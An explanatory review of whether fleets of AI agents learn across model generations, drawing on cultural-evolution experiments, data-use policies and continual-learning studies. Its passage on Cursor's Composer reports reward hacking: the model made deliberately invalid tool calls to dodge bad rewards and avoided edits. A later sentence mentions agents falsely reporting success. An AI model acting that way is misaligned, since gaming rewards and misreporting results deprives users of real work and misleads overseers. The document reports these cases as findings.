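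Populations with only semantic knowledge discovered about as many items as populations with only social learning, and both soon stopped progressing. Populations with semantic knowledge and social learning together discovered roughly twice as many as those with social learning alone. Copying spread successful recipes, which improved the networks, and the improved networks produced better combinations to try.

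An experiment with 1,243 people produced a similar result. Some participants saw pictures of real objects, such as a stone or a branch, and others saw abstract symbols instead. Those who saw symbols did no better than chance, even when they could learn from others in their group.

These results complicate Gopnik's distinction between passing on knowledge and adding to it. People acquire semantic knowledge largely from their culture, and it guides them towards new ideas. The simulated agents' sense of which items were alike closely matched that of a language model trained on large amounts of text. Some of that match was expected because people had designed the recipes to make sense, but it suggests that a language model could have the inherited knowledge it needs to search for new things intelligently. The simulated agents also found out immediately whether each combination worked. Astra similarly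 had a large stock of human mathematics for its Erdős problems and a program that could check its proofs.

#### Writing things down

The agents in *TerraLingua* are language models with fixed weights, so their societies can improve only by changing something outside the models. They live on a grid, where they gather energy, talk, reproduce and eventually die. They can also write texts that remain after they die and that other agents can read and extend. One agent, running on GPT-5.1, wrote, "The grid forgets; artifacts remember." These texts are close to the shared scratchpad that Karpathy described.

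Besides building on one another's texts, the agents divided up work, developed norms of cooperation and tried to set up systems of government. The researchers could trace differences between runs to particular innovations and ways of organising. Because the societies had no set goal and a separate AI system interpreted the logs, the experiment is better evidence that the texts grew more elaborate than that the agents became better at anything. It also does not rule out Gopnik's explanation. The models' training data included a great deal about governments and the division of labour, so the agents may have been re-enacting human culture instead of inventing their own.

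### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments tests the retraining loop that a company would run. In the experiments by Cook and Yaman and their colleagues, the agents worked on a single small task and received a clear signal of success. A fleet's successor would have to serve every customer at once, and many of the fleet's records would not show whether the work had gone well. The simulations also left out customers who refuse to share data and agents that mislead the next generation by falsely reporting success.

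The agents in *TerraLingua* are closer to commercial models, but nobody retrained them, so the study tests the notes a fleet keeps and not its weights. The simulated agents of Yaman and colleagues do pass on a trained network. But they start out knowing nothing about which items go together, while a commercial model has already been trained on much of what people have written. The hard question is whether a fleet's experience adds anything to that. A direct test would train two otherwise identical successors, one with the fleet's records and one without, and compare them on problems that people had not already solved.

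## How much of a fleet's experience reaches the next model

A successor model benefits from a fleet's experience only if that experience gets into its training. Human learners acquire only part of the skill of the teacher they copy, a loss Henrich wrote as α. A fleet can lose a lesson at several points between an agent's work and the next model's weights.

Suppose an agent is repairing a retailer's payment software, and one test keeps failing. After an hour, the agent finds that the test machine's clock runs on Singapore time while the software assumes London time. It has learned a general lesson, to check the time zone when a test fails only at certain hours, and a local one, that this firm's test machine runs on Singapore time. For these lessons to reach the next model, there must be a record of the work, the developer must have permission to train on it, and it must include evidence that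 the repair worked. Training must then store the lessons in a usable form, and later training must not erase them.

If half of all lessons got through at each of these five points, about 3% would reach the next model. A large fleet can make up for such losses when many copies learn the same thing. If agents at 200 firms each discovered the time-zone trap, the chance that at least one record got through would be above 99%. A lesson that only one agent learned would have a 3% chance. These figures are illustrative and assume that whether one record gets through doesn't affect the others' chances. In practice, one rule about whose data a developer may use can remove all 200 at once.

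### Which records developers may keep and use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all treat personal accounts and business customers differently. OpenAI trains on people's ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026). Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users opted in, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported that from 25 September 2025 it would train on them unless users opted out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as giving users a choice. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps their data for five years.

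Anthropic can use some records even from people who refuse to let it train on their data. *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists material that users submit with the feedback buttons and conversations that the company flags for safety review. The flagged conversations may help train the models Anthropic's safeguards team uses. Google may train on data that people with personal accounts share with its Gemini apps, according to *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*.

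Business customers' data, by contrast, stays out of training by default. Anthropic does not train on their chats or coding sessions unless they join its Development Partner Program, opt in some other way or send feedback, according to its *How do you use personal data in model training?*. Businesses can also choose to share what they send through OpenAI's API. Google promises not to use Workspace content to train generative models outside the customer's organisation without permission.

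| Developer | Personal accounts | Business customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | Does not train unless the customer opts in |
| Anthropic | Trains on chats and coding sessions unless the user opts out | Does not train unless the customer opts in or sends feedback |
| Google | May train on data that users share with Gemini apps | Does not train models for use outside the customer's organisation without permission |

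The developer has no record to train on when a business has a zero-retention agreement, under which the developer does not store what the business sends or receives. Anthropic overrode these agreements in June 2026 for its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and kept all traffic for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that Anthropic did not use this data for training and almost always deleted it after the 30 days. Anthropic later announced a system that uses customer-controlled cloud storage to hold the data it needs for detecting misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* promises eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until that system is ready.

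The retailer's lesson therefore probably stops here, because the retailer is a business customer. But a freelance programmer might make the same mistake while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a personal plan, and Anthropic could train on that session. Common lessons can therefore still reach the developer, but most lessons that come up only inside large organisations, such as how to move a bank's accounts to a new system without stopping payments, can't. This means the developer can learn from only part of the fleet, and that part does different work from the rest. Developers can change their terms, as Anthropic did in 2025, but businesses that pay for confidentiality would presumably resist.

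### A model that learns from its users every five hours

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI agents, and it retrains one of its models, Composer, on its customers' work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. The editor records how users respond to the agent's work, and Cursor turns their responses into rewards. Each round of training uses billions of tokens of interaction and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs its own tests on the new version and releases it if it has not become worse in any important way. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

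That speed removes most of the delay that makes retraining look so different from learning on the job. It also improves the training, because the model learns from the results of its own recent behaviour rather than an older version's. The signal is still noisy, and Jackson and colleagues write that progress requires large batches of data.

Cursor gave different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users and compared the results. With the improved version, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported its own figures, without error margins or the number of updates behind them. They suggest that the loop works, but they don't show whether the gains keep adding up over hundreds of cycles or soon level off.

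The model also learned habits that Cursor did not want. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files or running commands. The model then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad reward. It also learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was editing less and less. Any loop that passes on useful habits quickly will also pass on habits like these, and Cursor caught them because it was tracking the right metrics.

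Users usually respond within an hour, so their feedback can teach the model habits that soon please or annoy people, such as how much code to change at once and when to ask a question. It can't easily teach the model that a design which looked fine in March made the program hard to extend in December, because by then nobody connects the trouble with the edit. A reward is also only a number. If the retailer's programmer keeps the repaired code, training makes all the steps that led to it slightly more likely, including checking the clock, but the agent's explanation of why the clock mattered has no effect on the reward.

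The local part of the lesson is even harder to pass on this way, because records from other firms would cancel it out. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could keep such knowledge. They also expect agents to work on longer tasks, where feedback will be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work.

When a company moves its product to a different base model, what users taught the old weights does not automatically carry over. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same base model, Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot has published. A company that switches base models can train the new one on saved records, but a different model produced them, and Jackson and colleagues warn that such data makes training harder and more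 likely to push a behaviour too far.

### Storing a lesson and keeping it

A model can repeat a sentence from its training without being able to use it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested this with invented facts, such as that a metal named Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained small models with 4 or 8 billion weights on one fact at a time. Some models saw the same statement repeatedly in two formats, and others saw 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. The researchers then asked the models new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

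Each answer received two grades, one for containing the fact and one for answering the question correctly. Models that had seen only the repeated statement scored 26 to 28 points higher on the first grade than on the second, so they could often repeat the fact but not apply it. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 or 4 points.

Varied examples also greatly reduced forgetting. After learning 20 facts in a row, the model with 4 billion weights correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if it had learned them all from repeated statements, and 46% if it had learned them all from varied examples. The result depended mainly on how the researchers taught the later facts. Switching those to varied examples raised the model's accuracy on an earlier fact by 37.6 points, while changing how the earlier fact was taught made no clear difference.

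The model retained some information about facts that it could no longer answer any question about. It still assigned the original statements a much higher probability than it had before training, with a median of 69% of the initial increase remaining. Most of its wrong answers contained something from a fact it had learned later.

A big fleet could supply varied examples, since 200 agents that make the same mistake at different firms will describe it differently. If a lesson came from only one firm, the developer would have to write the variations. Even with varied examples, though, the model's average score on 100 unrelated questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after it was trained on 20 facts, and a developer would not release a model that had lost so much ability. But the experiment used invented facts, most of which contradicted what the models already knew, and these may be unusually disruptive.

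A benchmark study from July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compared eight ways of updating a model, mostly using one with 8 billion weights. The researchers set four kinds of task:

- learning three unrelated subjects in turn, namely tool use, finance and biology
- keeping up with facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, without damaging facts that had stayed the same
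- predicting from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days, with training on one year after another
- carrying out chains of actions in a web application, where each step depends on the last

| Method | What it did well | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the model's written instructions (GEPA, ACE) | Learned new material fastest | Lost most of its gains when the subject changed; damaged facts that had stayed the same |
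| Training on correct answers (SFT) | Passed a stronger agent's skills to a weaker model | Did not replace outdated facts; stayed near chance on share prices |
| Training that holds the model close to its earlier behaviour (SDFT, SDPO) | Added new skills while mostly keeping old ones | SDFT did not replace outdated facts, and SDPO replaced only a few |
| Reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers (GRPO) | Replaced some outdated facts without harming others | Got worse when the feedback was noisy |
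| Compressing text into a compact store (Cartridges, In-place TTT) | Mostly left existing knowledge alone | Learned little |

GEPA raised the model's score on the finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that ended with all three subjects at or above their starting scores. It did badly on the Wikipedia test, where the model has to give up an old belief, because it trains the model to stay close to its previous answers. The researchers call this "catastrophic memorizing". In the main version of the test, SDFT's score on unchanged facts also fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that version included many Wikipedia edits that only changed formatting. In a cleaned version, SDFT didn't harm the unchanged facts, though it still didn't learn the changed ones.

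The share-price results are less informative. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but the researchers tested only 50 reports from each year, so a similar score on a single year would not be far from chance. The finding that noisy feedback hurts reinforcement learning is more plausible, because Cursor needs very large batches to cope with noisy feedback, and each stage in this study had about 500 examples.

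The web-application test comes closest to retraining on a fleet's records. After training on records of a stronger agent's successful work, the small model completed 40% of the three-step chains, up from none, and 6.7% of the ten-step chains. So a model can learn a good deal from another agent's records, at least when that agent is stronger and someone has already picked out its successes.

Two studies from September 2026 reached different results on whether models retain knowledge as they are updated. *MedKIT* tested ways of adding medical facts to models and found none that both integrated the facts well and retained them reliably. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* continued training six models on text from after their original training data ended, then tested them with questions drawn from daily news. It found little forgetting, and five of the six models also became more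 accurate about events from before that date. It concluded that whether such training is worthwhile depends mostly on the quality of the new data.

The difference probably comes from the kind of training. A large amount of ordinary text covers both old and new subjects, while a short burst of training on a few isolated facts pulls the model in one direction. A large developer's training is more like the first case, and the developer can also mix in old data. It therefore probably loses fewer lessons to forgetting than to restrictions on data and the lack of clear outcomes. Outdated facts may still be harder to replace, since older text keeps repeating them.

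### Notes that one model leaves for the next

A lesson can also reach the next model without entering any weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how, after each task, an agent could write two kinds of text. Short memories, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German", stay in the context window. Longer documentation stays on disk, where the agent can look it up when needed.

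The essay estimates how long this could last, using numbers that its author says are made up. A model has a context window of a million tokens and needs 500,000 of them for its task, leaving 500,000 for memories. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, it fills that space in 50 days. By then, the developer has released a better model, which takes over the notes and compresses them. With a somewhat longer context window, the new model has room for another 50 days of memories. The author considers 1,000 tokens per task very high. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last more than a year.

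The calculation does not account for the detail lost in compression. If every new model halved the existing notes and added 500,000 tokens of its own, the total would never pass a million, because halving a million tokens removes as much as each model adds. But a 1,000-token lesson would shrink to about 31 tokens after five releases, which is enough to record the time zone of a test machine but very little for explaining the reasons behind a decision. A good model would not cut everything equally, but it would have to guess which details later models will need.

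Notes suit the local part of the retailer's lesson well. The retailer can keep them itself, so the developer doesn't need permission to train on anything, and the next agent can use the lesson the same day. But a million agents keeping private notes would learn a lot about their own employers, while the fleet as a whole would learn nothing unless the notes were shared or used in training.

Writing good notes is also difficult, because the agent has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't. Models sometimes bring up notes where they are irrelevant, which the essay's author still sees in Kimi K2.5. To address this, the essay proposes a training method in which one copy does a task and writes notes, and new copies use those notes on the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The model is rewarded for the combined results, minus a penalty for long notes. The author had not tried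 this method.

The July 2026 benchmark gives the idea some support. When a model with 32 billion weights built up a written playbook from its earlier attempts in the web application, its success on three-step chains rose from 32.4% to 46.5%. The playbook helped at every chain length, although the model still failed almost all of the ten-step chains. Playbooks did much worse at teaching the model new subjects, so notes seem better for procedures in a familiar setting than for building new abilities. *Prosaic Continual Learning* acknowledges a similar limit and predicts that real gains in intelligence will come only with each new generation of models.

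### More experience than any researcher

AI agents together gather research experience much faster than any person can. Yet for much of 2026, they were still worse than an experienced researcher at taking a project from first idea to finished paper. If a fleet learned from experience as a society does, one would expect its far greater hours of experience to show in the quality of its research by now.

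The objection is a good one against anyone who assumes that a fleet learns just because it accumulates hours. It is weaker evidence about what retraining could achieve, because most of those hours never reached any model's weights. A very large population that copied terribly would also have a lot of experience and gain little from it.

Research experience is also unusually hard to learn from. A researcher develops judgement partly by seeing how her choice of question turned out a year later, and few agents' records cover that long. Failures also teach little unless someone works out what went wrong. In Epoch AI's test on Erdős problems, Astra made 172 attempts on problems it never solved. A mathematician who had made those attempts would know which approaches looked promising and where they broke down, but a proof checker gives them all the same grade.

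Models solved open problems in late 2026, which has weakened the claim that they fall short of practised researchers, at least in mathematics. But these results don't show that fleets learn from experience, because a developer can use a proof checker to train a model on any number of practice problems without any customer records. The claim that models fall short has more force in fields without such a checker.

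When a company's staff use its models as research agents to improve its next model, the company owns the records and can keep them as long as it likes. Much of the work also has quick tests, such as whether a program runs faster or a small model scores higher after a change. So if fleet experience improves research ability, it will probably happen first inside the AI companies. Outsiders would see a better model at the next release, but they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the agents' work.

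## Whether identical copies accumulate less

The next model would learn little from a fleet's records, even intact ones, if all the copies had tried the same things. In Henrich's account of human culture, a population improves because its learners differ, so one occasionally surpasses the master they are all copying. Copies of one model all start with the same weights. When Patel made the case for AI firms in their interview, most of Henrich's doubts concerned this loss of variation.

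### What exact copying would remove

Henrich had no strong opinions about AI firms, but he told Patel about several sources of human innovation that they might lack. One is copying errors. Once a method is good, he said, doing it differently almost always makes it worse, so people have little reason to experiment. But they still make mistakes when they copy, and a huge number of innovations began with a mistake that gave a better result.

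Chance meetings matter too. Henrich cited a study that tracked phones in Silicon Valley and found that companies cite one another's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. He also mentioned shocks such as wars, pandemics, bad weather and economic crises, which bring new information into a society. He would worry about a system that is "too homogeneous" and has too little noise.

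His last example was an institution. He argues that one branch of Christianity turned European families into small monogamous households, which changed how whole societies worked, and that the change lasted because of its effects over centuries. He wasn't sure an AI would have thought of such a change.

Patel then described copying a successful company a thousand times. Henrich replied that copying can be too exact, because a practice that works today may fail in ten years when conditions have changed. But he conceded that a firm could fix this by keeping "lots of different variants". Patel also said that the hallucinations people used to complain about in language models are at some level no different from creativity. Henrich allowed that there might be a way to harness them.

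A fleet probably won't run short of shocks, because its users bring it changes from the outside world. A new tax rule, for example, reaches thousands of copies as soon as users ask about it. Developers can also produce mistakes deliberately by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. But a random mistake is useful only if somebody notices that it worked better, so Patel's reply is strongest where success is easy to check. Henrich's concession also requires more than it seems to, because variants that all return to the same weights at the next release would not stay different for long.

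### Groups that share everything at once

An experiment with people suggests that sharing every discovery immediately can hold a group back. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), 144 students in Montpellier played a computer game in groups of six, in which they had to invent a remedy for a virtual virus. Each player started with six ingredients and had 72 turns. On each turn, they combined three ingredients and saw the result's score.

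Some combinations unlocked a new ingredient that the player could use in better remedies. The new ingredients came in two lines, A and B, and a player could progress along either one. But after the third ingredient, the next discovery required the third ingredient from both lines.

In 12 of the groups, every player saw after each turn what the other five had made. Each of the other 12 groups was split into three pairs, and for the first 36 turns players saw only their partner's work. After that, players occasionally visited another pair for three turns.

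| | Reached the third ingredient in line A | Reached it in line B | Reached both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected groups | 50% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Partly connected groups | 91.7% | 66.7% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups did better at first. Players in both conditions adopted a useful new ingredient within two turns of its discovery almost 70% of the time. In the fully connected groups, this soon put everyone on the same line. Going back to the start of the other line would have meant lower scores, so nobody did, and these groups made their best remedy after only 35 turns on average. The pairs often went down different lines and combined their discoveries when they met. All seven groups that reached both third ingredients made something that no fully connected group made. In three of the five groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to choose the same line.

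Derex and Boyd designed the remedy game so that progress eventually required both lines, but not every problem does. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump to any point at any time. Better-connected groups did better. Players in the remedy game also copied recipes perfectly, so small isolated groups ran no risk of losing skills. Derex and Boyd expect that isolated groups would lose more in real life, and that some intermediate level of contact is best.

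Later findings are mostly consistent with this. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, report that intermediate levels of fragmentation maximise cultural accumulation. In the simulations of *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, adding links always raised the highest level of development but steadily reduced the number of different innovations, and the average payoff peaked at an intermediate number of links. In real societies, knowledge is often spread across people. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a BaYaka population in Congo whose members together know 32 medicinal plants, though no one person knows them all.

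Between releases, a fleet's copies cannot see one another's work, so they are even more isolated than the pairs in the game. But isolation helped the pairs because each pair could build on its own discoveries for 36 turns, and a copy with fixed weights can do this only through its notes. At each release, every copy switches to the same new weights, much as the fully connected players all adopted the same recipe. A fleet that worked this way would converge without much of the separate exploration that made the pairs succeed.

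A developer could copy the better design by training several versions of a model on different customers' records, letting each build on its own results for several rounds, and only then training one model on all their findings. Nothing about AI prevents this, but it costs more than running a single version, and progress would be slower at first.

### How alike models are

Separate versions would help only if they tried different things. Models from different companies are a useful test because they differ more than copies of one model do.

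Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured similarity by converting every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When the same model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as alike, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. The 25 models' metaphors about time formed two visible groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

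Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*. They point out that any two sensible answers to the same request will look alike because they share a topic and a format. They therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found a typical similarity of about 0.7. Of these pairs, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggested.

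The metaphors also turned out to form one group, not two. Of the original answers, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving, while rarer ideas made up the rest. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may be reflecting how people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the ones they received.

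They also showed that better instructions can increase variety. When they told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of how widely the answers spread rose from about 44 to 120. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. So a developer can easily make a fleet's answers look more varied, but it is less clear that this makes the copies produce more ideas.

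Unlike the other two studies, *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compares models with people, giving a broad set of language models and a group of people the same standard creativity tests. The models' answers were much more like one another than people's answers were, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured. This is the most direct evidence that a population of models varies less than a population of people.

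Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking randomly among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. This may be because accurate models fail mainly on questions with a very tempting wrong answer or a mistaken answer key. But if the pattern reflects how models think, variation among them could shrink as they improve.

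Forecasting results are similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for human forecasters. By the formula Ferreira used for votes among copies, three forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

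The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable. The human figures come from earlier research whose participants did not answer the same 568 questions. All three models are also old.

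A test on Colombian law suggests that part of the difficulty is picking out the right answer among many. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so someone who could check answers could have found correct ones that the vote missed. This may be why Astra did better on Erdős problems with repeated attempts, since a proof checker can pick out one success among many failures.

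All these studies gave every model the same question. A fleet's copies get different work from different customers, so their records vary even if the copies think alike. This variety helps most with lessons that come from the work itself, such as how unfamiliar software behaves. It helps much less when a problem needs an unusual idea, because a thousand copies facing different versions of that problem may all try the obvious approach.

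### Training on a model's own output

If a fleet's records contain mostly the model's own work, retraining could also reduce variation from one generation to the next. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described a problem of this kind in 2024, which they called model collapse. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse to a model's output being a simplified version of the real world. A new model trained on that output learns the simplification, and its own output is simpler still. After enough rounds, performance drops badly.

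Rare knowledge disappears first when models are trained on other models' output. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions an unusual repair method, and a model reproduces it at exactly that rate. If the developer draws 10,000 documents from the model to train the next one, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the method. The next model then cannot learn it, and neither can any later model trained only on the next model's output. A skill could vanish from Tasmania in a similar way if nobody in one generation happened to learn it well.

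The danger depends on whether the developer keeps the old data. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that developers can avoid collapse by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. In the example, the repair method stays in the training set because the original documents do. Models have also improved greatly since then, although AI now writes a good deal of the text online. Collapse is therefore mainly a risk when developers carelessly discard old data, and a developer that retrains on a fleet's records has no reason to throw away its human text.

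A milder loss of variety is still plausible. Jiang and colleagues suggest contamination from synthetic data as one possible reason that models from different companies give such similar answers, though they did not test this. Keeping old data also cannot fill a gap in a fleet's records, which contain results only for methods that agents tried. If agents always patch a faulty program and never rewrite it, rewarding their successes will make them better at patching and even less likely to try rewriting.

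### People who rely on AI

Zhong and colleagues studied a related problem in human groups. They used a simulation built on Henrich's model of Tasmania to examine what happens to a society's skills when its members use AI to help them learn. The simulation does not model a fleet of AI systems.

Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both α, the skill lost in copying, and β, the spread among learners, so people get closer to the master but their results become more alike. Asking AI for suggestions and then writing the essay yourself reduces variation a little, and having AI write the whole essay reduces it much more. In one comparison, light users' α was 20% lower and their β 5% lower than for people without AI. For heavy users, both were 50% lower.

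The simulated heavy users did better at first, but after 18 generations the light users overtook them. Henrich's formula shows why. Take 1,000 people learning a skill with an α of 7 and a β of 1:

| | Average learner's distance below the master | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.4 | +0.5 |
| Light use | 5.1 | +1.5 |
| Heavy use | 3.2 | +0.2 |

Heavy use brings each learner closest to the master, so it is best for the individual. But it produces fewer people who surpass the master, and the group progresses more slowly. Light use is best for the group in this example because it reduces copying loss much more than it reduces variation.

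People in the simulation tend to adopt the habits of those with greater skill, so heavy use spreads when everyone mixes freely. Light use can take over if people belong to separate groups and mostly copy members of their own. In one run with 1,000 people in three groups, this happened when 85% of contacts were within the group. In another set of simulations, it required more than 90%. The boundaries slow the spread of heavy use long enough for groups of light users to pull ahead and become worth copying. As in the remedy game, separation preserves variation that later proves useful.

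The result follows largely from the assumption that AI narrows variation by a fixed amount. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has properly tested either their model or Henrich's against data. They add that learning with AI might be faster, so a society could reach a very high level of skill before progress stalled.

### A thousand people and a million copies

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much variation a fleet could lose before it gains less than a smaller, more varied group. Before copying loss, N learners gain β(0.577 + ln N) per generation. With a β of 1, a group of 1,000 people gains 7.5. Suppose a million copies vary less, with a β of 0.4. They gain 5.8, and the fleet would need about 75 million copies to match the thousand people.

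Copying loss can reverse this. If the people lose 7 in copying, their skill rises by only 0.5 per generation, and the fleet does better if its own loss is below 5.3. The last column of the table gives this break-even loss for other amounts of variation.

| Learners | β | Gain before copying loss | Fleet beats the people if its loss is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 1 | 7.5 | |
| 1,000,000 copies | 1 | 14.4 | 13.9 |
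| 1,000,000 copies | 0.4 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 copies | 0.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 copies | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Variation matters so much because the gain is proportional to β but rises only with the logarithm of N. Halving β halves the gain, while doubling the number of copies adds only 0.7β. If β were zero, the fleet would not improve no matter how many copies it had, even with perfect copying.

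The value of 0.4 is invented. The studies of how similar models' answers are suggest that models vary less than people, but none measures how often a copy does a job better than its predecessors, which β represents. A fleet's copying loss is also unknown and could be very large for some kinds of lesson.

Counting every copy as a separate learner favours the fleet. If a million copies made only 1,000 really different attempts between them, their gain with a β of 0.4 would be 3.0, and their loss would have to be below 2.5. The formula also assumes that the next generation learns from the single best performer. A developer would have to find that copy among a million, which is practical only where a program can check the results.

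A fleet's main advantage is its size, and how much size helps also depends on the shape of the distribution of learners' results. Henrich's Gumbel distribution has a long upper tail, so very large improvements are rare but possible. Going from a thousand learners to a million doubles the distance between the best learner and the average under this distribution, but increases it by only about half under a normal distribution. A fleet would therefore gain much less if mistakes led to large improvements less often than Henrich assumed.

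The calculation also understates how quickly a fleet could improve, because it compares progress per generation rather than per year. A human generation lasts about 25 years, and a developer that released two models a year would go through 50 generations in that time. A fleet that improved by only 0.01 per release would keep pace with people who improved by 0.5 per generation. Faster turnover could therefore make up for a lot of lost variation, as long as each release improved at least slightly on the last.

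But the formula treats skill as a single number that can always go higher. In the remedy game, the fully connected groups also copied their best player and improved quickly, then got stuck because the next step needed a discovery from a line nobody had followed. More releases would not have helped them, because each would have started from the same place.

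## Who decides what is kept

In the remedy game, each player decided whose recipe to copy. Human cultures work this way on a larger scale. A cook's method survives if some of her neighbours or children take it up, and it can die out in one village while another keeps it. In a fleet, the developer decides for every copy at once what the next model will learn from the last one's work. It makes that decision at four points:

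1. Logging: which events leave a record at all.
2. Filtering: which records to throw out, because the data-use terms forbid training on them or because they look useless or harmful.
3. Rewards: what counts as success, and how much weight each measure of success gets.
4. Release: whether the new model replaces the old one.

A later choice can't restore what an earlier one removed. If the retailer's payment session never enters the logs, training can't reward what the agent discovered about time zones. In human culture, many different people make these choices. An engineer remembers what struck her as odd, her colleagues decide whether she is worth listening to, and each firm decides whether to change its practice. They make many mistakes, but they seldom all make the same one at the same time.

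### Why copying needs selection

Copying alone does not necessarily make a population better off. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed this with an imaginary animal, the snerdwump. Its environment has two possible states, each of which suits one of two behaviours. The right behaviour raises an animal's fitness, roughly its expected number of offspring, from w to w + b, and the wrong one lowers it to w − b. Individual learners always find the right behaviour, but they lose a share c of the benefit in the process, much as a rat that tries new foods sometimes eats poison. Their fitness is therefore w + b(1 − c). Social learners avoid this loss by copying a random member of the previous generation.

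The behaviour they copy may be out of date. In each generation there is a probability u that something disturbs the environment, which is then equally likely to be in either state. Every copied behaviour goes back to an animal that learned it individually, perhaps many generations ago, and on average it brings no benefit if a disturbance has happened since. When a share p of the population copies, a copier's fitness settles at

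w + b(1 − p)(1 − u)/(1 − p(1 − u))

if copying itself is free. The table uses w = 1, b = 1, c = 0.5 and u = 0.1.

| Share that copies | Fitness of a copier | Fitness of an individual learner | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 30% | 1.86 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| 60% | 1.78 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 89% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Everyone | 1.00 | | 1.00 |

Copiers do better than individual learners until they make up 89% of the population, so natural selection increases their share up to that point. By then the average is back to 1.50, the same as before anyone copied. Rogers concluded that if human culture helps people, it must do so through some feature his model leaves out.

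The snerdwumps' average peaks when about 60% of them copy, but copying spreads past that point because each one still gains by it. A developer can decide how many copies of its system explore and how many repeat what already works, so it could hold the balance where the fleet as a whole does best, provided it can find that point.

*When does selection favor learning from the old?* reports that adding age groups does not change Rogers's result, and that culture raises a population's fitness only if it makes individual learning more accurate or easier. One strategy that works is to copy first and switch to individual learning if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* reports that when most animals imitate without such checks, they amplify one another's errors, as when a single nervous wildebeest starts a stampede.

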